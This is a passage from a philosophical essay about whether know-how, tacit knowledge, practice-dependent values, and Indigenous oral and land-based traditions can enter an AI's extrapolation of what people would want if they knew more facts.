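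Barker thinks intellectualists should accept that last point. The usual counterexample is Pat, a ski instructor who has trained Olympic competitors in stunts he has never been able to do himself. In a survey of 190 people, 81% judged that Pat knows how to do the stunts but can't do them. Barker replies that Pat knows how *one* could do the stunts, not how *he* could.

Philosophers' intuitions about such cases conflict, and Farkas (2018), in *Know-How and Non-Propositional Intentionality*, suggests relying less on the ordinary phrase "know how". She defines practical knowledge as an ability to succeed reliably at something, refined by reflecting on how to succeed. This definition usefully gives thought a role in the potter's skill without turning the skill into a list of truths.

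In value extrapolation, an AI that adds a sentence to K has not given the skill to the person it is modelling, whether Ryle or Pavese is right. On Ryle's view, the potter's skill belongs to p. Pavese treats it as a fact in K, but a person can grasp that fact in the practical form only if her hands can already carry out the steps, so the representation r that matters is available only to a trained p. An intellectualist can therefore accept the format claim in full.

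Intellectualism does count against the selection claim. If know-how is knowledge of facts, then even "if we knew more facts" includes the potter's know-how. Ryle gives a different reason for the same conclusion. He thought know-how was knowledge in its own right, and that knowledge advances "chiefly" through people's growing mastery of methods.

### Telling someone how

If know-how consisted of facts, it seems that people should be able to pass it on by telling each other as easily as they do other facts. Poston (2016), in *Know How to Transmit Knowledge?*, argues that they can't, and that know-how is therefore a different state from knowledge of facts. Hannah can learn that Bill's bicycle has a flat tyre because he tells her so, but she can't learn how to ride it that way. Carter and Pritchard, in *Knowledge-How and Epistemic Value*, describe an expert guitarist, David, who tells Roger every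 finger movement in his signature riff. Roger may learn that this is the way to play it, but he won't know how to play it.

Cath, in *Intellectualism and Testimony*, replies that Bill doesn't know the fact Hannah needs. Bill knows that w is a way he could ride in his normal physical state, but Hannah would need to know that w is a way *she* could ride in hers. Because she has never trained, that claim is false, so Bill can't know it or pass it on. He can truthfully tell her that she could ride that way after training, but that isn't the fact she needs.

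Cath contrasts this with a door that opens when you enter the code 4359 and pull the handle up. Hannah can already press buttons and pull handles, so she could open the door this way, and Bill can tell her so. Peet also argues in *Testimonial Knowledge-How* that people sometimes gain know-how simply by accepting what someone tells them.

Cath's reply may defend intellectualism against Poston's objection, although Mary, the swimmer who lost her memory, is still a problem for it. Mary learns a true fact about what she can do in her present state, and it doesn't help her. But if Cath is right, it is harder to extrapolate by adding facts alone. K should contain truths, and "w is a way Hannah could ride now" isn't true until Hannah has trained. An AI therefore has to change p before it can add this fact to K, so it can't produce the skill by adding the fact.

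The door example also suggests that a statement can pass on know-how if the listener already has the component skills. An experienced potter might learn a new way to attach a handle from one sentence, while a beginner might need weeks. So how much craft knowledge an AI could put into K as statements depends partly on whom it is modelling.

### What the cyclist can't say

Michael Polanyi was interested in why skilled people so often can't say what they know. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he considered how a cyclist keeps her balance. When the bicycle starts to fall to one side, she steers towards that side and follows a curve. For a given tilt, the curvature she needs is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. In symbols, if her speed is v, her tilt is θ and g is the acceleration due to gravity, the radius of the curve is roughly

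R = v² / (g tan θ).

At a tilt of five degrees, the radius of the turn is about 19 metres for a cyclist riding at four metres per second, and less than five metres at half that speed. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule. It would be little help to a beginner, because she would fall before she could work out the radius.

Polanyi explained such cases by distinguishing what people attend *from* and what they attend *to*. A man who feels his way with a stick attends from the pressure in his palm to the kerb that the stick touches. If he concentrates on his palm, he loses track of the kerb. A pianist who starts to concentrate on her fingers may have to stop playing. On this view, some knowledge stays unstated because people can use it well only while their attention is on something else.

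This explains why the person with the skill can't state it, but not why nobody else could. Polanyi himself describes an experiment in which psychologists showed people many nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People came to expect the shock when they saw those syllables but couldn't identify them when asked, even though the psychologists had a list of them.

Polanyi went further and held that all knowledge is either tacit or dependent on tacit knowledge, because a formula is useless to someone who doesn't understand it or see where it applies. This is close to Ryle's point about the road to Henley. Even if Polanyi is right, it may still be possible to state some tacit knowledge.

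### A laser that nobody built from the journals

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge in physics, where people try hard to write everything down. He studied physicists who were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in 1970. Collins interviewed scientists at British laboratories, and later at North American ones, about where they had got their information and whether their laser worked. Success was easy to recognise, since a failed laser produces no beam.

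None of the laboratories he studied built a working laser from written sources alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already built one, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between laboratories. An informant who understood the laser but hadn't built one was not enough. Some groups failed even with a good informant.

One problem was that the lead between a capacitor and an electrode had to be short, and at first even people with working lasers did not know that its length mattered. A visitor who copied the layout of a working laser would copy the short lead too, but someone working from a circuit diagram would see only a line, which could stand for a wire of any length.

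Collins studied a small number of laboratories, and he couldn't assign some to read journals and others to make visits. The laboratories were competing, and some scientists answered questions truthfully but didn't volunteer everything they knew. Once someone had noticed that the lead had to be short, anyone could write that in a sentence. The study is therefore good evidence that a written record can be incomplete even when experts write it for other experts, but much weaker evidence that a better record would also have failed.

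### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge by what prevents people from stating it. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, may not realise that the listener lacks it, or, as with the laser's short lead, may not have noticed it themselves. An AI could recover much of it by asking better questions and comparing many workshops.

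Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body. Scientists can describe what a cyclist does, as Polanyi's rule shows, but human brains are too slow to ride by the description. Collins suggested that in very low gravity, where a bicycle would topple slowly, a rider might have time to steer by the rule. So there is nothing mysterious about this knowledge. People on Earth simply have to acquire it by training. (Whether a machine could learn a skill that nobody has put into words is a separate question.)

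Collective tacit knowledge is part of how a community lives. Collins's example is riding a bicycle in traffic, as opposed to balancing on one. A cyclist has to judge whether a driver will give way and what a glance means, and the answers vary by city and change over time. She learns this by living among people who ride and drive there, and her knowledge becomes outdated if she moves away.

Collins thought that nobody knows how to make collective knowledge explicit. That may be too strong, because a patient observer could write down a good deal about how people drive in Naples. But the account would go out of date, and a reader, much like Ryle's weak chess player, would still have to judge how it applied to situations the observer hadn't described.

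A potter can have all three kinds. She may never have mentioned that she keeps her clay under a damp cloth, because everyone she knows does the same. She eases the pressure of her hands before she can say why. She can tell which of her pots would look too showy at a funeral in her village, though she might struggle to give a rule that would still hold in twenty years.

Acquaintance doesn't fit neatly into Collins's scheme. Miller (2022), in *Epistemic Actions, Abilities and Knowing-How*, argues that acquaintance, propositional knowledge and know-how can't be reduced to one another, although nobody could have one without the others. Glick considers how an intellectualist might reduce acquaintance, by saying that knowing George Bush is just knowing that he exists, under a special "acquaintance-based" mode of presentation. Glick expects no philosopher to find this convincing, because nobody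 has an intuitive idea of what thinking that someone exists under such a mode would be. A potter's knowledge of her teacher is similar, because a biography would give a stranger many facts about the teacher without acquainting the two.

The table below sorts these kinds of knowledge by what an AI would need to include in its model. Strictly, only the statements would be additions to K, because training, membership and contact also change p.

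| Kind of knowledge | Example | How it could enter the extrapolation | What a written statement would provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional knowledge | Uneven walls are more likely to crack | As a statement | The knowledge itself |
| Know-how made up of skills the person already has | Opening a door with a code | As a statement | The know-how itself |
| Relational tacit knowledge | The laser's lead must be short | As a statement, once someone notices it or agrees to share it | The missing information |
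| Somatic tacit knowledge | Riding a bicycle, raising the wall of a pot | Only as a trained body | A description that a beginner can't yet act on |
| Collective tacit knowledge | Judging what drivers in a particular city will do | Only as membership of a living group | A description that goes out of date |
| Acquaintance | Knowing one's teacher | Only through direct contact | Facts about the teacher |

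## Are some values understood only by taking part?

A missing skill matters to an extrapolation only if having it would change what someone wants. Several philosophers argue that it often would, because some values are hard to understand without taking part in a practice, but their claims differ in strength. The most modest is the help claim, that practice helps people understand a value. The necessity claim is that nobody can understand the value without practice. The boldest is the authority claim, that only practitioners may assess it.

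### The child who plays for candy

In *The Nature of the Virtues*, an extract from his book *After Virtue*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1981) imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who doesn't want to learn it but badly wants candy. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and he plays so that it is difficult but possible for the child to win. While candy is the child's only reason for playing, the child has every reason to cheat. MacIntyre hopes the child will eventually start to care about what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of strategic imagination, and a child who cheats after that defeats only himself.

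Candy is an external good of chess, because there are other ways to get it. Its internal goods come only from playing chess or very similar games. MacIntyre thinks people can describe these goods only by talking about such games, and can recognise them only by playing. He concludes that anyone without that experience is "incompetent" to judge them.

He reserves the word "practice" for complex, cooperative activities with their own standards of excellence, in which people's idea of what they are aiming at develops as they improve. He counts farming as a practice but not planting turnips, and presumably he would count pottery but not pulling up a single even wall. The child's aim develops in this way, from wanting candy to wanting to play well, whereas Fred wants the diamond throughout. No fact about where to find candy would have changed the child's aim like that.

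Aims can also change over generations. In MacIntyre's account of portrait painting, medieval painters of saints weren't trying to produce a likeness, but some fifteenth-century Flemish and German painters were, down to the heavy eyelids and the lines around the mouth. Rembrandt then combined icon and likeness in a kind of portrait nobody had been able to conceive of before. Reading a treatise on anatomy would probably not have made an icon painter want what Rembrandt wanted. MacIntyre adds that painters discover a second internal good, the life of a painter.

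MacIntyre's candy story is invented. It describes how practice could change what someone wants but gives no evidence of how often it does, and many real children presumably take the candy and stay bored. MacIntyre also concedes that the people who can judge painting include anyone "willing to learn systematically what the painter has to teach". A critic who had spent twenty years looking at portraits with painters might qualify without ever having painted. So his examples support the necessity claim only if that kind of study counts as taking part.

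### The same facts, seen differently

John McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, makes a similar argument about moral character. He thinks a kind person has a reliable sensitivity, much like perception, to what a situation calls for, and that no set of rules could replace it. If you tried to write down everything that kindness requires, you would eventually meet a case where following your own rules struck you as wrong, even though you hadn't changed your mind. For instance, sparing people's feelings is usually kind, but sometimes the important fact is that somebody else has a right.

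Even a longer rulebook for kindness would depend on a shared sense of how to apply it, which people acquire through examples and a shared way of life. McDowell supports this with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to "add 2" and correctly writes out the series as far as 1000, but then continues with 1004 and 1008. Nothing he wrote earlier ruled this out, and he may insist that he is still doing the same thing. McDowell infers that even a rule this simple works only among people who share a sense of what counts as continuing in the same way.

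His account of what people notice bears more directly on extrapolation. Suppose two people both know that there is a party tonight and that a friend is in trouble and would welcome comfort. One sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters, and the party stops counting as a reason for anything. The other weighs the friend's trouble against the party. In the earlier notation, K is the same for both, and W(p, K) differs because p does. Learning another fact about the friend might not lead them to agree.

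McDowell's case against rules depends partly on his assumption that real kindness never leads to wrong conduct. On that assumption, a single case where a rule leads to wrong conduct is enough to defeat it. Someone who would settle for rules that usually hold, or for a list of considerations that always carry some weight, could write down much of what kind people know. McDowell also grants in a footnote that people can appreciate a way of thinking from outside if their own is similar enough.

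### Learning to want something

In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, L. A. Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. A friend who has accepted says that he is very happy, and that you would have to become a vampire to understand why. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it, and also changes your core preferences. Her everyday example is having a first child.

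Paul thinks the change in knowledge can cause the change in preferences. Once you have had an experience, you can accurately imagine other situations that involve it, and what you discover by imagining them may change what you care about. She argues that descriptions can't start this process, just as words can't tell someone who has never seen colour what light blue looks like.

Paul writes about people who have to choose before they know and can't undo the choice. An AI that modelled you both with a child and without one would avoid part of that problem, but not the difficulty Sobel and Rosati found in comparing whole lives. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* also raises the possibility, which it credits to the philosopher Olivia Bailey, that people who go through a change like becoming a parent lose access to what their earlier experiences were like. If they do, ten years of practice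 can't be treated as simply adding to what a person knows.

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks such changes are usually more gradual. As Thomason explains in a review of Callard's book *Aspiration*, people who decide to become parents have typically imagined it for a while and watched other people's children with parenthood in mind.

Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, distinguishes valuing something from believing that it is valuable. She believes that opera is valuable, but it doesn't matter much to her. Her mother values it, which would explain an expensive trip to the opera festival in Bayreuth. Someone who values opera is moved by it, treats it as a reason to do things, and thinks these responses are warranted. If an AI added "opera is valuable" to Callard's K, nothing would change, because she already believes it.

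People often have to practise before they value something they already believe is valuable. Callard's example is Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music but takes a music appreciation class, listens to one piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He would say that he is doing this for the music, and he isn't doing it to relax or to seem sophisticated. But he knows that he doesn't yet appreciate the music. Callard calls this aspiration. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), she argues that people like Bill act on a special kind of reason, which she calls proleptic. They pursue a value while aware that their appreciation of it is defective.

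Bill is a more promising case than Zhuang's David, who may feel nothing about the music festival near his flat. If an AI told Bill that he would love string quartets after ten years of listening, he would have his own reason to care, since he is already trying to become someone who does. But a review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, complains that Callard's aspirants have only an intellectual respect for what they pursue and no desire to do it. The complaint seems fair in Bill's case, at least given how people usually come to music, since many start because they heard something they liked.

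Callard also assumes that the changes she discusses are changes for the better. That assumption is reasonable for studying education, but not for value extrapolation. A cult recruit may also work hard, with help from mentors, to care about something he doesn't yet understand, and an AI that looked only at his effort could not tell him from Bill.

### Ceremonies that train feeling

Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BCE, didn't believe in ghosts but thought people should sacrifice to the dead. Xunzi says, in the translation that Seiwert introduces (*Xunzi*, 2025), that rain after a prayer for rain is no different from rain when nobody has prayed. Yet he admiringly describes a mourner who presents each dish as though someone were going to taste it. When the guests leave, the mourner sees them out, changes his clothes, returns to his place and weeps as though the dead person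 had left with them.

Xunzi's explanation is that grief comes over people unexpectedly, even in pleasant company, and stays frustrated if they have no proper form for expressing it. He had a similar view of desire. People who want things without limit will fight over them, which leaves everyone poor, so the ancient kings devised rituals that both nurture desires and keep them within measure. *Emotions, Measurement and the Technê of Practical Wisdom in Xúnzǐ's Ethical Theory* (Virág 2022) describes how he compared the training of human nature to crafts, such as steaming warped wood straight or making a pot from clay. On Virág's reading, he wanted more than control over unruly feelings, and thought that in the wisest people well-formed feeling goes together with an accurate grasp of what a situation requires.

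So Xunzi already knew that nobody eats the food, which seems to undermine the sacrifice, and he still wanted to make it. An AI that corrected the belief about ghosts and then deleted the wish to sacrifice would get him wrong. He also stayed attached to ritual while reflecting on it, which Bernard Williams thought people could find difficult.

But Xunzi gives little support to the view that judgement should be left to participants. He believed that only sages clearly understood the rites, and that the common people, who took part by custom, mistook them for a way of serving ghosts. He evidently did not think that taking part was enough for understanding. And since he could explain the point of a sacrifice in a page of prose, a reader who has never performed one can learn something from him.

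In the 1990s the anthropologist Saba Mahmood did fieldwork among women who met at five mosques in Cairo to teach one another Islamic piety. Her paper *Feminist Theory, Embodiment, and the Docile Agent* (2001) reports that the women deliberately used outward behaviour to produce inner states as well as to express them. A woman who didn't feel modest would act modestly and expect the feeling to follow. One woman said that wearing the veil is embarrassing at first, but that in time you feel uncomfortable without it. Mahmood compares this discipline to a pianist's years of practice.

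On this account, an outsider who asks only what the veil symbolises will miss much of what it does for the woman wearing it. Mahmood's fieldwork is better evidence than a thought experiment that people train themselves in this way, but it is weaker evidence about what the training achieves. A hostile reviewer in the *Middle East Quarterly* complained that her later book contains almost nothing about how attending the groups affected the women's thinking and lives. Even if the training reliably produces the feeling, that alone doesn't establish that the women have come to see something true about modesty.

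### Knowledge that moves people to act

Another Confucian idea would join knowing and wanting even more closely. In *Is There Something More Than Knowing-how and Knowing-that?*, a post on the blog *Warp, Weft, and Way*, the philosopher Yong Huang argues that moral knowledge includes an inclination to act on it, which Ryle's two kinds of knowledge leave out. You can know that you ought to love your parents, and know how to do it, for example by keeping them warm in winter and cool in summer, and still not love them.

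Huang takes this idea from Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty Confucian who held that people who know what is good and don't do it haven't really known it. Wang compares this knowledge to smelling a foul odour, which you hate as soon as you smell it, without first deciding to. A reader of the blog suggested the name "knowing-to", which Huang liked. Huang adds that people with this knowledge won't always act on it, since another inclination may be stronger.

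A second reader worried that knowing-to might just be knowing that one ought to do something, which would make it knowledge of an ordinary fact. Huang accepts that description only if the knowledge includes the inclination to act. But then an AI can't put knowing-to into K, which was meant to hold only knowledge, without also putting in a desire. Suppose one family teaches its children to love their parents and another teaches them to hate a neighbouring clan. Both groups grow up inclined to act. Somebody has to decide that the first inclination is knowledge and the second isn't, and Brandt kept such influences out of his test to avoid deciding this in advance. Wang may have been right about moral knowledge, but an AI could use his idea only if it already had a view about what is good.

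### What outsiders can learn

Memoirs, novels and conversation can help people understand a value without taking part. People who have never fought in a war, for example, learn something about it from soldiers' letters. Paul accepts that metaphor, images and poetry can suggest what an experience is like, but only to someone who has already had the right sorts of experience. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* cites other writers, including the psychologist Paul Bloom, who argue that testimony can be enough for a rational decision about a transformative experience.

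They could be right without refuting her account of what experience teaches. One of her examples is durian, a fruit that some people think smells like dead rats. Like Sobel's travellers, you could sensibly buy one because a friend who shares your tastes recommends it, and still not know its flavour.

How much an outsider can learn also depends on her past experience. A retired weaver might understand a potter's reasons after an hour's talk, because she knows what it is like to struggle with a material and then learn to work it. An office worker might need a year of evening classes in pottery. This fits both MacIntyre's allowance for "some other game of that specific kind" and McDowell's footnote about affinity. The claim that understanding a value requires taking part in the practice is more plausible if experience of a sufficiently similar practice also counts. This weaker claim still implies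 that facts alone can't teach the value to someone who has neither kind of experience.

### Can insiders be trusted?

People who take part in a practice also have reasons to misjudge it. A potter may need to believe that her ten years of work were well spent, which is the sunk-cost fallacy of treating time she can't recover as a reason to carry on. Habit can make any routine feel right. And most people who hated pottery have left, so a survey of working potters will make the life look better than it would be for most of us.

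An AI could get round that last problem by modelling one person after ten years at the wheel, whether or not she would have stayed. That would not answer Paul's worry about the vampires, whose enthusiasm may come from what the bite did to their desires. The Cairo women's training raises the same question. *Jadaliyya*, describing Mahmood's book, says their piety seems to "bow to the patriarchal logic of fundamentalist Islam". If the practice makes a woman uncomfortable without a veil, her discomfort can't by itself settle whether the practice is good for her.

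People who left a practice without bitterness may be the best witnesses to its value. Callard went to graduate school in classics without quite knowing what she wanted from it. She worked through thousands of pages of translation and grew grateful to the generations of scribes who had copied the texts. She now calls her career as a classicist "brief and doomed". She no longer has that career to defend, but she still describes what she found in classics as valuable. Her case is also slight evidence that someone can come to appreciate a practice without being bound to it.

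Cruel practices are the main difficulty for the authority claim. An outsider may need years to learn to tell a fine pass of the bullfighter's cape from a merely showy one, but can already see that the bull is bleeding. MacIntyre argues that no practice can flourish without justice, courage and honesty, but he is thinking mainly of how practitioners treat one another, and he grants that great violinists can be vicious. His argument therefore doesn't rule out cruelty to the bull. Many practices also serve people who don't take part in them, and a patient can tell whether her pain has gone without having studied medicine.

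The main defenders of practice also don't think that insiders should simply be left to their standards. MacIntyre says that beginners must accept the best standards reached so far, but that these standards are open to criticism. In Virág's account of Xunzi, people who merely conform to established standards are middling, while the sage can evaluate them.

### What the three claims would require of K

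Let q be the person p after long practice has trained their hands and attention. If the help claim is true, K can remain a set of statements, as long as it includes what practitioners say about their own work and the AI presents it in a rich form, such as a film or a memoir. The AI would then treat W(p, K, r) as an estimate of W(q, K), and should expect a larger error for the office worker than for the weaver.

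The necessity claim is more demanding, because no added description or better film could fully convey the values it covers. The AI would have to work out W(q, K) directly, by modelling the person as trained. It would also have to give q the ordinary facts, including the price of factory mugs, or it would be consulting someone skilled but misinformed. This requirement is plausible where much of a value lies in what taking part is like, or where people need training to perceive it. Even then, q's answer shouldn't necessarily override p's, because the practised self might understand pottery better and still be wrong about whether p should give up a career for it.

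The authority claim concerns whose answers count, not what K must contain. Under it, the AI would discard W(p, K) for everyone who hadn't taken part in the practice, however much they knew. Only bullfighters would then decide about bullfighting. If a village had to choose between damming its river for irrigation and keeping the salmon run, only people who had both farmed and fished would be entitled to compare the two ways of life, and the village might not have any.

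## What counts as knowledge in land-based and oral traditions?

Land-based knowledge is harder to move to another place than a craft skill such as pottery, because people learn and maintain it through their community's continuing activity and obligations in a particular place. Communities often pass it on in stories, and one story may record an event, teach a rule and show who owns a valley. An AI that kept only the factual statements in such a story would be treating the rest as something other than knowledge. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how the people who tell the story use it.

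### Place-names at Cibecue

*Stalking with Stories*, by the anthropologist Keith Basso (1984), describes how Western Apache people used place names in Cibecue, Arizona, a settlement of about 1,100 people. Basso and a colleague recorded 296 names within about 104 square kilometres. Most are complete sentences, such as "water flows downward on top of a series of flat rocks", and about 90% describe what the place looks like. Eleven of the 12 people Basso consulted preferred the longer names because they contained more information about the place. This part of Apache knowledge is already factual, and an AI could add it to K as it stands.

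Place names have another use in what Basso calls historical tales, which usually take less than five minutes to tell. Each tale begins and ends with the name of the place where the events happened and describes someone who suffered after breaking a rule. Apaches tell one because somebody has recently done something similar, though they don't name the offender, and they compare telling it to shooting an arrow.

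In June 1977, a 17-year-old Apache woman, home from boarding school in Utah, went to a girls' puberty ceremony with her hair in pink plastic curlers. Apache women wear their hair loose at these ceremonies, out of respect and because they believe it helps the ceremony work. Nobody said anything to her. Two weeks later, at a family birthday party, her grandmother told a tale about an Apache policeman who arrested another Apache for killing a white man's cow, at a time when many Apaches were dying of hunger and disease. Somebody bewitched the policeman, so he kept forgetting to report the crime and made a fool of himself in front of an army officer. The young woman got up and walked home. "I shot her with an arrow," her grandmother told Basso. By the time Basso drove her past the place in the tale, about two years later, she had thrown the curlers away, and she told him, "It stalks me every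 day."

A purely factual record would lose the tale's lasting influence on a particular person, which is the main reason for telling it. The record could include the place, the policeman, the rule about hair and even that the grandmother aimed the tale at her granddaughter. But a reader would not be the person in the wrong, sitting among relatives who knew it, and would not pass the place for years afterwards.

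Basso took much of his explanation from one medicine man, Nick Thompson, and confirmed almost all of it with other people in Cibecue. His evidence that the tales change behaviour comes mostly from what people told him, and Thompson said that some tales have no effect. Perhaps any public criticism would have made the young woman give up her curlers, though her lasting connection with a place is harder to explain that way. Someone could also accept that the tale moved her and still doubt that she had learned anything true, since the tale condemns Apaches who behave like white people, and not everyone will agree that wearing curlers was a fault.

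One such custom faded even though the places it relied on were all still there. "Speaking with names" is an abbreviated way of talking that relies on place-names, and Basso said in the Los Angeles Times' *Apache Custom of 'Speaking With Names' Gets Lifeline* (1996) that he hadn't come across it for about 15 years.

### Learning with consent in the sugar bush

In *Land as pedagogy*, Leanne Betasamosake Simpson (2014) retells a story she learned from Doug Williams, an elder of the Michi Saagiig Nishnaabeg in Ontario. A girl called Kwezens is collecting firewood in early spring when she sees a squirrel nibbling a maple tree and sucking the bark. She copies it and tastes sweet water. She makes a cut in the tree, collects the sap in a birch-bark container and takes it home, where her mother cooks meat in it. The next day her mother, grandmother and aunts come to see, but at first no sap runs.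 Her mother rubs Kwezens's back and says she believes her anyway. Then the sun warms the tree and the sap begins to drip.

The story's factual content is that maple sap is sweet, it runs when the weather warms up, and people can boil it down to sugar. Simpson says that settlers who make commercial syrup reproduce this content every year but miss the wisdom behind it. Kwezens learns because she is curious. Simpson takes it for granted that Kwezens offers tobacco to the tree before cutting it, which begins a relationship of respect between them. Kwezens also learns that her family will believe her even when her demonstration fails. None of this improves the syrup, but Simpson thinks it is most of what the story teaches.

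Simpson thinks real learning requires the informed and honest consent of everyone involved, including the tree. She contrasts this with her own schooling, in which nobody asked what interested her. She also thinks it makes no sense for everybody to master the same facts, because Nishnaabeg society needs people who are good at different things. *Kwe as Resurgent Method* describes Nishnaabeg ways of generating knowledge as practices that "continually generate consent".

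An AI that extrapolates people's wishes can add facts to K without teaching anyone, so in one sense it needs nobody's consent. But it still has to assume how the modelled person learned those facts. A Nishnaabeg girl who learned about maples by following a squirrel might want different things from one who learned the same botany at a compulsory school, even if both could pass the same exam. This is another form of path dependence, and one can accept it without believing that trees consent.

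Simpson is arguing for the rebuilding of her nation and doesn't compare what children learn in the two settings. Her view of commercial syrup is also too sweeping, since some farming families must have taught their children to tap maples with patience and affection. Her point about access is stronger. She calls the loss of land by far the largest attack on Indigenous knowledge, and a girl who can't reach the trees can't learn this way, however good the books are.

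### Obligations as part of knowing

Glen Coulthard, a political theorist from the Yellowknives Dene First Nation in northern Canada, introduced the term "grounded normativity" in *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014). He uses it for the land-based practices and long experience of the land that shape how people think they should treat one another and other living things. He quotes a story from the Dene elder George Blondin in which a hunter named Edward hears a raven croaking and watches it fly back and forth in the same direction. Edward follows it and finds two moose. After killing them, he leaves some fat meat on the snow for the raven because he knows he would have had no meat that day without it.

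The factual content is useful to any hunter, because a raven that behaves like this may have seen a moose. But someone who kept only that fact would have no reason to leave the meat. An AI could add that Dene hunters leave meat for ravens, but this would describe a local custom and leave out the obligation, since Edward thinks he owes the meat.

Coulthard also has political reasons to be wary of governments that offer to include Indigenous peoples. In *From Recognition to Decolonization*, an interview with Gardner and Clancy, he describes how Canada moved from openly excluding them towards managing their claims through recognition. A government that decides which claims to recognise stays in charge, and an AI that decided which parts of Dene knowledge to admit to K would have similar power.

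The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte, in *What Do Indigenous Knowledges Do for Indigenous Peoples?*, distinguishes two ways Indigenous knowledge can be valuable. It has "supplemental value" when it fills gaps in scientists' data. Inuit hunters in Clyde River, in the Canadian Arctic, said the wind was becoming harder to predict from day to day. The local weather station didn't show the same changes, partly because it stood on flat ground while the hunters travelled through more varied country. The scientists added stations and kept comparing the readings with the hunters' observations. This is an easy case for the "knew more" clause, because the hunters had facts that the scientists lacked.

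Knowledge has "governance value" when a people uses it to decide how to live and plan together. By the early 2000s, fewer than 50 lake sturgeon a year were spawning in the Manistee River in Michigan. The Little River Band of Ottawa Indians brought tribal members and biologists together to plan the fish's recovery, and each meeting began with a ceremony and continued over a feast. The band now raises young sturgeon beside the river and releases them at a public ceremony attended by up to 600 people. An AI that kept only the facts about sturgeon could probably design a good hatchery, but it would lose the tribe's part in deciding what the river is for and its reasons for wanting the fish back, which include restoring the relationship between sturgeon and people.

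A people may also need to keep acting on what it knows in order to learn more. Karuk people in California used to burn their land, and one study found that fire improved about three quarters of the species they used for food or cultural practices. US agencies banned the burning in the twentieth century. Ron Reed, who is Karuk, points out that the ban also stopped the practices that would have produced new knowledge. Even a perfect record of how people burned in 1850 might be a poor guide in a warmer climate.

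In *Sciences of Consent*, Whyte (2020) describes traditions in which knowledge is inseparable from responsibility, and quotes the Anishinaabe scholar Deborah McGregor, who writes that traditional ecological knowledge "is something one does". On this view, irresponsible research doesn't produce knowledge. That is hard to accept in the ordinary sense of "knowledge", because a biologist who took salmon without permission could still correctly measure the rings in the fish's ear bones.

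### The adaawk in court

In *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide how much weight to give oral history as evidence in a land claim. Hereditary chiefs of the Gitxsan and Wet'suwet'en peoples had claimed 58,000 square kilometres of British Columbia. As evidence, the Gitxsan presented their adaawk, formal histories of each House (a kin group with its own chief and territory). The Wet'suwet'en presented their kungax, songs or dances that connect chiefs to their land.

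People perform these histories, called adaawk, at feasts, where anyone who disputes a detail can object. *Sovereignty's Alchemy* (Borrows, 1999) explains that the host House tells its history and describes its territory in front of chiefs from other Houses, who validate what they have heard. This process is something like peer review, although adaawk are traditionally oral.

The trial included 318 days of testimony. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Delgamuukw Case*, elders testified in their own languages, and the judge, Allan McEachern, ruled in March 1991. He admitted the adaawk and kungax as evidence because there was no other way to prove the two peoples' history. But he gave them no independent weight. According to an analysis by the Centre for First Nations Governance, scientists or the written record had to corroborate them. McEachern objected that they were not literally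 true, mixed fact with belief and contained myth. He also thought that too few people could verify them and that they gave too little detail about particular pieces of land.

In December 1997 the Supreme Court of Canada overturned the trial judge's findings of fact. Chief Justice Antonio Lamer noted that McEachern's complaints apply to some extent to all oral histories, so by McEachern's reasoning no oral history could carry independent weight. Lamer held that courts must adapt the rules of evidence to put oral histories on an "equal footing" with historical documents. He also pointed out that McEachern had rejected some of the chiefs' sworn statements partly because their communities had discussed land claims for decades, even though a history counts as common reputation only if the community keeps discussing it.

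The Court ordered a new trial rather than deciding the chiefs' claim, partly because they had changed its form on appeal. Lamer wrote that a new judge might well reach some or all of the first judge's findings. According to the Centre for First Nations Governance, the retrial never took place. The Court therefore required judges to take oral histories seriously, but it did not decide whether these ones were accurate.

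The judgment also treats oral histories mainly as evidence of past events. Lamer recognised that they express a people's values as well as its past, but called this "tangential" to finding the historical truth. Palmer (2000), in *Evidence "Not in a Form Familiar to Common Law Courts"*, finds this troublesome because moral obligations are a key feature of the histories. The legal scholar Val Napoleon argues that McEachern could not recognise an adaawk as a legal and political institution. In later work, Napoleon explains that Gitxsan people use oral histories as legal precedents when they reason about present-day problems.

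If a court kept only the factual content of an adaawk, it would have evidence about who lived where but would lose the law that the adaawk contains. That may be acceptable when the question is who occupied a valley before the British claimed it. The aim of value extrapolation is to work out what people would want, so a history's moral obligations can't be tangential to it. An AI could follow the Supreme Court's rule exactly, giving oral histories the same weight as documents, and still discard those obligations, which matter most for extrapolating values.

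### Stories about a rising sea

Some oral histories may do remarkably well even on a strictly factual test. In *Aboriginal Memories of Inundation of the Australian Coast Dating from More than 7000 Years Ago* (2016), the geographer Patrick Nunn and the linguist Nicholas Reid collected Aboriginal stories from 21 places around the Australian coast, all about the sea covering land that had been dry.

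To date a story, they worked out how much lower the sea must have been for its details to be true, then used geologists' estimates of past sea levels to find when it was last that low. For example, if people in a story walk to what is now an island, the sea must have been low enough to expose the ground between the island and the mainland. This method dates the conditions described in the stories to between about 7,250 and 13,070 years ago.

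One of the stories belongs to the Ngarrindjeri people of South Australia. The ancestor Ngurunderi pursues his two wives, who have eaten fish forbidden to women. As they try to cross to Kangaroo Island on foot, he makes the sea rise and drown them, and they become the small islands in the strait. A geologist might keep only the walk and the rising water and leave out the rule about the fish, although breaking that rule causes everything else in the story.

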